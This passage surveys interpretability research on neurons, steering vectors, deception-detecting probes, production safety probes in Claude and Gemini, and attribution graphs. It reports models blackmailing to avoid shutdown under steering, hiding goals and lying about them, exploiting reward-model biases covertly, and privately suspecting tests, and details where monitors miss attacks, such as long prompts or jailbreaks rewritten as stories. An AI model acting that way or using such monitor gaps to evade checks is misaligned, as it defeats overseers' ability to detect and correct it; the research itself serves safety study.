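In October 2026, Nick Cammarata went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had helped find the cat-and-car neuron and was now at Goodfire, an interpretability tools company. He argued that he and the rest of the field had misread the original evidence for superposition, and that researchers can study neurons directly. He called the essay a working hypothesis.

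According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, he now interprets the cat-and-car neuron as detecting a V shape shared by cats' faces and the fronts of cars. This is testable, since such a neuron should also respond to V shapes that belong to neither. If he is right, later neurons still could not use its response alone to detect a cat, but the response would no longer be an arbitrary mixture.

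*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a neuron for cars seemed to spread its signal over several neurons for dogs. Cammarata and Olah took this as a sign that the network was storing "car" in a combination of dog neurons for later layers to use. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of no other published example.

He then retrained InceptionV1, in which almost none of the last layer's neurons had been easy to interpret. He kept the size and training data the same but made architectural changes of a kind that others had introduced to help deep networks learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. He repeated this with versions that differed in size by a factor of 300. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car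 where a large version had several. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, the small versions should have mixed unrelated things instead.

This is good evidence against superposition as the explanation for that network. But the result may not carry over to language models, which have to handle far more concepts than an image classifier that sorts pictures into a fixed set of categories.

For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in these models can take strongly positive or negative values, and he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. By the most generous measure in an OpenAI project that he had started, published in 2023, about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable.

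Some of this increase comes from better tools. One neuron responded to text about the *Titanic* and to other passages that seemed unrelated. The next word in many of those passages was "boat", a pattern the earlier tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. Some of the increase also comes from a broader idea of what counts as one job. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata regards this as natural growth from one meaning to the next, but someone who saw only the finished neuron might reasonably count two jobs. He says the percentages depend on how one separates one job from another and on how many weak activations one includes.

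### Testing the claim

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many separate groups of neurons. Setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen groups to zero raised the loss by only 2.9%. So the model depends mainly on strong activations, which are also the easiest to describe.

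AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because even a description as broad as "American geography" would probably do well for a neuron that responds to Colorado, since few random passages mention either. A stricter test was to replace a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% as much of the damage from removing the neuron as the best possible replacement of this kind could. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

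*Media Monitor* reports that several researchers were unimpressed by the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch and said it makes the underlying problems no easier, though he had praised the field's pace of innovation in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). Jacob Hilton of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center put the share of the best models' inner workings that anyone understands at under 0.01%, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook much. Cammarata agrees that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

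Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are less contradictory than they look, because it is possible to label every neuron without understanding the mechanism they form. Explaining a mechanism also requires showing how the neurons together produce the answer.

That gets harder as models grow. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, took Goodfire's 2.9% rise in loss as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to stay within it. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

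| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 and 14 billion | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 and 7 billion | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 and 8 billion | 121,000 and 170,000 |

Even with a perfect one-line label for every neuron, a full account of one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would take 286,000 lines. This is far more than the 200 neurons for verb agreement because those explain only why the model prefers one verb form to another, while the 286,000 preserve nearly everything it predicts about the next word. inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons in the Qwen model Goodfire tested, rather than 7.8%, if the count includes a group of neurons that processes every token, which Goodfire had left untouched.

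Whether a neuron looks polysemantic also depends on whether you examine its inputs or its outputs. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its value. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, therefore examined what neurons add as well as when they are active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active on questions about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and about the author of a Gospel. It looks polysemantic from its inputs, but in both cases it makes "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

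In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tried using such neurons to detect harmful text without any training examples. The neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The SAE features in DeepMind's experiment had also done worse than trained classifiers.

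## 2023–2026: steering and monitoring models without a full explanation

People can change what a model writes, or detect a forbidden request, without settling whether neurons or features are the right units of analysis. With enough examples, they can find a useful direction in the model's activations by averaging them or training a probe. From 2023 on, researchers used such directions to steer models, and by early 2026 Google and Anthropic were running probes on real traffic.

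### Love minus hate

Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it writes. Suppose you want more cheerful text. You run the model on a set $P$ of cheerful texts and a set $N$ of gloomy ones, save the activations at one layer, average each set and subtract. During generation, you add a multiple $\alpha$ of the difference:

$$v = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} h_p - \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{n \in N} h_n, \qquad h' = h + \alpha v$$

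Suppose each activation has two numbers. Two cheerful texts give (4, 1) and (6, 3), which average (5, 2). Two gloomy ones give (1, 2) and (3, 4), which average (2, 3). The difference is $v$ = (3, −1). If the activation is (2, 4) partway through a new text, adding half of $v$ gives (3.5, 3.5).

The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, but leaves accidental differences. If the second number tracks formality and your cheerful texts happened to be less formal, steering will also make the writing less formal. Steering can also be too strong. With $\alpha$ = 2, the activation becomes (8, 2), which is outside the range of the four texts, and later layers may turn it into nonsense.

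Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, steered a model using only one pair of prompts. They subtracted the activations on "Hate" from those on "Love" and added the result to the model's activations as it completed "I hate you because". The model wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, put wedding words into more than 90% of completions, compared with about 2% without the vector.

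They also steered Meta's OPT model away from toxic language. Its average toxicity score fell from 0.134 to 0.112, while a measure of awkward writing rose from 8.9 to 13.8. Asking OPT in the prompt to be less toxic raised both scores, to 0.200 and 54.3. But OPT had not been trained to follow instructions, so this was a weak test of prompting.

*Improving Activation Steering in Language Models with Mean-Centring* (2023) replaced the single pair with averages over two sets of texts. In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) proposed a wider programme of reading and controlling properties such as honesty and power-seeking from the top down, without first working out the model's circuits.

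### Personas and emotions

By 2025, researchers could build such vectors, called persona vectors, from a description of a character trait (explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). An automated procedure collects activations with and without the trait, then subtracts the average without it from the average with it. Adding the vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it can suppress a trait the model picked up in later training. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present, without changing the activations.

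Emotional tone can be steered in a similar way, though not equally well in every direction. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment that pushed activations along a line between anger and joy. Three raters, who did not know the direction of the push, all agreed that the tone had shifted as intended. Text pushed toward joy stayed fluent, but text pushed toward anger became garbled profanity.

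*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports a more specific effect in models that take both text and images. Steering changed the emotion a model identified in a photograph in 47% of cases, but changed the gender it identified in only 2%. Vectors made from text and vectors made from images had similar effects on how the models interpreted images, even though the two kinds were not closely aligned. This suggests that several directions can produce the same effect, so a vector that steers a model successfully need not be the one the model itself uses.

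### Steering against prompting

Most people who want a chatbot to mention baseball would just ask it to. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared steering with this obvious alternative. They tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in two instruction-following Gemma models. A judge, itself a language model, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept ($c$), following the instruction ($i$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

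$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5 overall, and a zero on any of the three ratings makes the overall score zero. If a steered model writes about baseball but does not address the question, its answer therefore scores zero.

The benchmark also measured how well each method detects a concept in text, using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen passage with the concept scores higher than a randomly chosen passage without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

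| Method | Steering (0–2) | Detection (AUROC) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Finetuning, three versions | 0.615–0.741 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained for both tasks | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Counting words | not tested | 0.914 |

Prompting steered the models better than any other method tested. Increasing the strength of a steering vector did not make it match prompting, because stronger steering always made the models worse at following instructions. In detection, counting words did nearly as well as the best methods, so those results are less impressive than they look.

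The linear probe was among the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer. In general, a direction that is good for reading a property can be poor for changing it, because adding that direction may change other properties too. Suppose the first number in an activation is cheerfulness plus loudness, and the second is loudness alone. A probe can recover cheerfulness exactly by subtracting the second from the first, so its direction is (1, −1). Adding that direction to the activation would make the text quieter as well as more cheerful. If cheerful and gloomy texts are equally loud on average, the difference between their averages lies along (1, 0), and adding that would increase cheerfulness without changing loudness.

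Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argued that the benchmark had been unfair to SAEs because many features had bad labels. They relabelled features of Gemma 2 9B by matching them to the tags people had put on Stack Exchange posts, and chose a separate strength for each feature. SAE steering then came close to finetuning, though it still trailed prompting. Bad labels were clearly part of the problem, but some of the gain may come from easier concepts, because the finetuning score came from the original benchmark, which used different concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones. They call steering "controlled" damage to a model, more useful for research than in products.

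### Vectors that push the wrong way

Steering that works on average can still backfire on individual inputs. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) tested steering vectors on many sets of questions about a model's behaviour. Every method of building the vectors moved the models towards the intended answers on average, but 29–43% of individual samples moved away from them. On the six least steerable sets, about half did.

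*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that results varied greatly between inputs, and that some vectors stopped working after reasonable changes to the prompt. How well steering worked depended more on the set of questions than on the model. A later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), attributes part of the problem to models' preferences for particular answers, such as "A" over "B", even when the training examples are balanced.

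Researchers can spot some bad steering vectors before using them. Each pair of contrasting examples gives a difference in activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. According to the 2025 study of reliability, when the differences point in similar directions, the vector tends to steer more strongly and less often has the opposite of the intended effect.

Steering a model towards one behaviour also changes others. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as being concise or refusing requests, in three open models. Between 47 and 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. A separate model then scored the texts produced with each of these vectors on all 67 behaviours, from 1 to 4.

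Steering one behaviour significantly changed between 22 and 33 others. The typical side effect was small, at 0.20–0.25 points, but random vectors moved the scores by only about 0.007. Most of the variation followed a single pattern, in which models became either more elaborate or terser.

People often check for side effects of steering by measuring how similar two vectors are, but similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in those effects. It can't predict them well because it is the same in both directions, while the effects can differ in sign depending on which vector is used. Steering Gemma-3-4B to be thorough made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Low similarity to the direction for refusing harmful requests was also no evidence that a vector would leave refusals intact.

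Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how steering at one layer changes later layers. They used unsteered text to learn a map from activations at the steered layer to activations a few layers later. They then applied this map to each steering vector and measured the result with a probe for the other behaviour. In 68–78% of cases, this correctly predicted whether a major side effect would strengthen or weaken that behaviour.

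### Two features for "green"

A feature's downstream effects also help predict whether it can steer the model at all. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that were active when a model answered "What is the color of grass?" Both were most active on text about green and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other did nothing.

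The difference came from the features that each one feeds into. The feature that had seemed to have no effect fed mostly into features for colour codes in computer programs. When the researchers instead asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature did change the answer, from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue.

They then made ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, with one in each group that steered the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to steer. A score of 0 means it always ranked the right feature first, and random guessing gives 0.5. When it saw only the texts that most activated each feature, it scored 0.457, barely better than guessing. Adding the words that each feature promotes and its downstream connections improved the score to 0.355. This result is preliminary because it comes from only ten groups,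 and it leaves most of the problem unsolved.

In a test where an AI assistant could avoid a shutdown by blackmailing someone, Claude Haiku 4.5 usually refused. Strengthening one feature related to desperation made it commit the blackmail, but strengthening similar-looking features did not. The effective feature was connected to features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for talking about it.

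### Probes for lies

Unlike steering, monitoring reads from a model without changing it. In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, and many others have since extended or tested this approach. According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the standard training data for such probes are pairs in which a model produces the same statement under an instruction to be honest and under one to deceive. Some probes are nearly perfect on data like this but worse than chance elsewhere, because they have learned to detect something other than deception, such as negation, writing style or how probable the text is.

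von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated some of these possibilities. In one test, the model has to answer "What is 7+6?" in square brackets. One reply is "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction. The other is "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. A probe that confuses honesty with obedience will pick the wrong answer. Other tests made false answers more probable than true ones, or gave the model a character who believed something false.

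They also collected 8,916 answers from three models, half of them written as characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Many of the eight earlier probes failed to flag the characters' falsehoods, especially when the true and false answers followed the same description of the character, and all eight failed at least one of the three tests. A new linear probe, trained on simple facts and on answers that conflict with instructions, passed all three, so the earlier failures were largely due to the training data.

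Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on about 153,000 conversations of 28 kinds. In most of them, the deception is a statement that contradicts something earlier in the conversation, so the labels do not depend on guessing what a model believes. They then tested the probes on AI agents that had a normal task and sometimes a secret harmful one. After each action, they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for "Yes" and "No".

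The best probe reached an AUROC of 0.987 in one set of tests, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the agent's actions. On the largest Qwen model, at a 1% false-alarm rate, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor based on Kimi K3. The comparison left out monitors that can also read an agent's written reasoning.

Probes can also detect lies that readers can't detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested two models that denied having the same hidden goal, one truthfully and one falsely. With the written reasoning removed, the denials looked the same, but a probe told them apart with an AUROC of 0.995. However, across the eight models with hidden goals, comparing the probabilities each model assigned to "Yes" and "No" in answer to a question about its honesty worked about as well as the probe.

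One of those models promoted a fictional company to paying customers and denied doing so. The probe caught 94% of its false denials to those customers, with a 2% false alarm rate. With users of the free version, the model behaved normally and gave the same denial. The probe flagged only 2% of those denials, perhaps because the model represented the denial as true in that setting. Even so, a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the hidden goal.

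Training a model against a detector can make the detector less reliable, because the model may learn to evade it instead of becoming honest.

A probe can have a very high AUROC and still miss many cases when few false alarms are allowed. One probe in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.979 for detecting agents that falsified information. It caught 56.8% of cases with the threshold set to flag 2% of harmless turns, and only 18.9% with the threshold set to flag 1%. The agents were Gemini models, and the researchers replayed their transcripts through a different model and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore detected signs of deception in the text, not in the deceiving model's own activations.

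### Probes in Claude and Gemini

A deployed system can tolerate more false alarms from a probe if each alarm only triggers a second check. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Anthropic to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations from all of Claude's layers as Claude answers. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a smaller language model also scores the conversation, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it.

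The probe adds almost no computation because Claude has to compute the activations anyway. By the paper's estimate, a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while even a 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

In a December 2025 trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of conversations to a second check, and the complete system flagged 0.05% of all conversations for refusal. A language-model classifier run on every conversation had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.038%, but used about 40 times as much compute.

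Testers spent about 1,700 hours and made 198,000 attempts to get around the system with the probe. They found one serious weakness, and no attack worked on all eight of their target questions. An earlier version without the probe had five serious weaknesses in 569,000 attempts. These successes are too few to show whether the probe made the system safer, but it did make the system about eight times cheaper.

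Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe similar work at Google DeepMind on requests for help with cyberattacks. They compared a plain linear probe, a redesigned probe that they selected for further work, and a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, that reads each prompt:

| Error | Linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
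| False alarms, ordinary short prompts | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms, harmless security questions | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| False alarms, harmless long prompts | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Missed attacks, short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed attacks, long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Missed attacks, several turns | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed attacks, known jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
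| Missed attacks, rewritten as stories | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The linear probe missed nearly every attack in long prompts because it averages its score over all tokens. If each token of an attack scores 10 and every other token scores −1, a prompt with 100 of each averages 4.5. If the same attack sits among a million other tokens, the average is about −1, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

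The selected probe instead averages scores over windows of ten tokens, giving more weight to tokens that seem relevant, and uses the highest average. This creates the opposite risk, since a longer prompt has more windows that can score high by accident. One variant that looked for the highest-scoring single tokens missed no attacks in long prompts but flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but it required 22 times the resources.

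The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. Using Flash only when the probe was unsure gave fewer errors than using Flash every time, and cost about a fiftieth as much, though the margins of error were wide. Google has since put probes based on this work into Gemini.

Kramár and colleagues could fix the failure on long prompts without knowing how Gemini represents an attack, because the cause was in the probe's own formula. The formula does not explain the failures on attacks rewritten as stories. To predict which rewordings the probe will miss, they would have to know what it responds to in a request. They cannot learn this from error rates, which only measure how often the probe fails on the kinds of prompt they tried, so they have to run another test for each new kind.

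## 2025–2026: tracing steps and reading unspoken content in production models

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published two papers on tracing the steps that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of the time, takes to produce an answer. Tracing these steps can help explain why a model gave a particular answer, which a probe's failure rate does not show. In 2026, the company introduced two methods for describing a model's activations in words.

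### A stand-in for the model

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, began by training a cross-layer transcoder. This is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but instead of rewriting an activation it imitates what the feed-forward blocks do. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of the block at that layer and at every later one:

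$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists the values of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the block's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%.

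Replacing the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder gives a replacement model, built from features that people can try to label. For a small 18-layer test model, the replacement's top prediction matched the original's on only half of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer and position as an "error node", and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected version always gives the same output as the real model, so matching outputs are not evidence that the two work the same way.

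With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, from the tokens of the prompt and from error nodes. If feature $s$ has the value $a_s$ and connects to feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, its contribution is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

These contributions are the arrows in an attribution graph. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for saying "Austin" gets 2 from a Texas feature, 1.5 from a feature for naming capitals and 0.5 from an error node. Its total input is 4, and the eighth that comes from the error node is unexplained.

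Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. A pruning algorithm removes the parts with little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by a fifth. The researchers then group similar features by hand and draw a simple diagram of the groups they find most interesting.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". Haiku could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first. In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". A shortcut operates alongside this two-step route.

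The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made Haiku complete the sentence with something other than a capital.

They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" and noted which features were active for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This shows that Haiku uses the state to work out the answer.

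Less expectedly, Haiku seemed to plan rhymes before writing a line of poetry, rather than improvising until the last word. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Haiku began the second line. Suppressing them there and activating a feature for "green" changed the probabilities for the last word, while the same intervention at other positions had no effect.

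Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words.

### Adding 36 and 59

Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One computes the last digit of the sum, which is 5 for numbers ending in 6 and 9. Another estimates the sum at about 92, and combining the two results gives 95.

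A feature could not detect the sum in one step, for a reason that Ameisen and colleagues derive from how features work. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, $f(a, b) = g(a) + h(b)$. It follows that

$$f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need positive inputs for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. If each number contributes separately to the input, the inputs for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 have the same total, so at least one of them would also be positive, and the feature would be active for a sum that isn't 5. The graph does contain an intermediate step, with features for particular combinations such as "one number ends in 6 and the other in 9".

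Interventions mostly confirmed this account. Suppressing the features for the final 6 disrupted the last-digit route but left the size estimate mostly intact. Haiku then confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. But suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 expected from adding 6 to 6, so the graph is better at predicting which route an intervention will damage than what answer will result.

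When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had found the sum, it described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, add the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the graph shows a different one. Models learn to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, and that process doesn't require their explanations to match their own computation.

### What the graphs leave out

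Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter, and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

An error node has no arrows leading into it, so a researcher who traces an answer back to one has to stop there. In a representative graph from the 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the answer traced back through features to the prompt, and the rest started at error nodes.

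The graphs also omit how attention heads decide where to attend. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph links each of the three letters to its word. "National" has almost no influence in the graph, although the model must account for the N already in the prompt. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects attention weights, which the method treats as given. Their interventions also hold those weights fixed, so they cannot reveal what the graph misses about how the weights are set.

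More generally, a change to the replacement model had much the same effect one layer later as the same change to the real model (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The effects diverged over further layers. A graph is therefore more reliable for neighbouring steps than for a long chain.

Anthropic released tools for making such graphs on open models in May 2025. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI.

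### Activations rewritten as sentences

Someone has to label and group the features in a graph before it can be interpreted. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to describe activations directly. Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the model had to be trained without correct descriptions to learn from.

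They used two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation $h$ and writes a text $z$ of a few paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, sees only the text and tries to recover the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert h - \text{AR}(z) \big\rVert^2$$

where $\text{AR}(z)$ is the reconstructor's guess. The score is the share of the variation in activations that the guesses account for. Always guessing the average activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

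To score well, the text must carry information about the activation, but it doesn't have to be readable or true, so the two models could develop a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. In early experiments without this step, the models in some runs began producing garbled text even as their scores rose. To check the finished descriptions for a hidden code, the researchers shuffled the points in them, paraphrased them and translated them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

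Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation that ended with a reply in Russian, the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" made no difference. The researchers suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This is the best kind of result for the method because the evidence that confirmed their suspicion did not depend on the descriptions.

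In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator to return 492 for a problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own result. An attribution graph supported this interpretation. At the tool's output, features for "ends in 91", active since the original question, outweighed a feature for "ends in 92".

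The descriptions can also contain suspicions that a model never writes down. In the test where Claude can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its reasoning did not mention that the situation might be a test. But one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

Nobody can observe what a model believes, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether such descriptions became more common when they should. They sampled 50 positions from each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to being tested. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of conversations. In seven of those ten, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it was being tested. The method also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. Making the test prompts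 more realistic lowered the share of flagged conversations or left it unchanged.

These results are better for comparing tests than for estimating any particular rate. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because they covered only 50 of several thousand positions and usually missed the relevant passage.

### Invented details

The descriptions contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description falsely stated that the text mentioned the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a real chronicle. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, although the reconstruction score kept rising.

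Reconstruction is only a weak check on individual claims. Deleting true claims from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but only on average. Readers can check claims about the text against the text itself, but the method is attractive because it also produces claims about what a model suspects or intends, and nobody has measured how many of those are made up.

The old objection to powerful probes also applies here, because the verbalizer is itself a language model and might infer things that the model under study did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the risk is limited because the verbalizer receives only one activation, not the whole conversation.

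One of their tests shows why the question is hard to settle. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained on documents about a fictitious Oxford study, which listed biases in the systems that score models' answers during training. The model had then learned to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. AI agents had to discover this behavior. With the verbalizer, they could succeed without access to the training data, while features from a sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. Some of the verbalizer's descriptions named the Oxford study. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the same model, so it had also learned about the study and may have drawn on its own weights as well as the activation. This matters more to a researcher who wants to know what the activation represents than to an auditor who only wants to find the problem.

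### Words the model is ready to use

The logit lens is a simpler method that describes an activation with single words from the model's vocabulary. It computes logits from the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the layers after it. This works well near the end of the network. In earlier layers, the model represents things differently, and the top-ranked words often make no sense.

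In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a correction, the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final residual stream would change if you slightly changed each number in the stream at layer $\ell$. The researchers average it over many cases:

$$J_{\ell} = \operatorname*{mean}_{p,\; i \le j}\; \frac{\partial r_{j}^{L}(p)}{\partial r_{i}^{\ell}(p)}$$

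Here $r_{i}^{\ell}(p)$ is the stream at layer $\ell$ and position $i$ when the model reads prompt $p$, and $L$ is the last layer. The change happens at position $i$, and its effect appears at the same position or a later one, $j$. The average covers all such positions in 1,000 prompts that resemble the model's training text. To read an activation $h$ from layer $\ell$, you multiply it by this table and then compute scores for the vocabulary as the model normally would:

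$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\, \text{norm}(J_{\ell}\, h)\big)$$

$W_U$ contains the model's output vector for each token, "norm" is the model's usual rescaling, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. If $J_{\ell}$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the formula becomes the logit lens.

Averaging over prompts separates directions that raise a word's logit in many contexts from those that raise it only in a particular one. Suppose a small push along direction A raises the logit of "Spanish" by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in three prompts, while the same push along direction B changes it by 0.9, −0.5 and −0.4. The average is 0.3 for A and 0 for B, so the lens associates only A with "Spanish", even though B has the largest effect in any single prompt.

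The tuned lens, an alternative, also fits a map for each layer but trains it to predict the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues found that it tends to skip to the answer instead of showing the intermediate steps they wanted to see. The Jacobian lens showed those steps when Claude Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. With the model's depth scaled to 100 layers, 21 reached the top of the lens's list first, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last layers.

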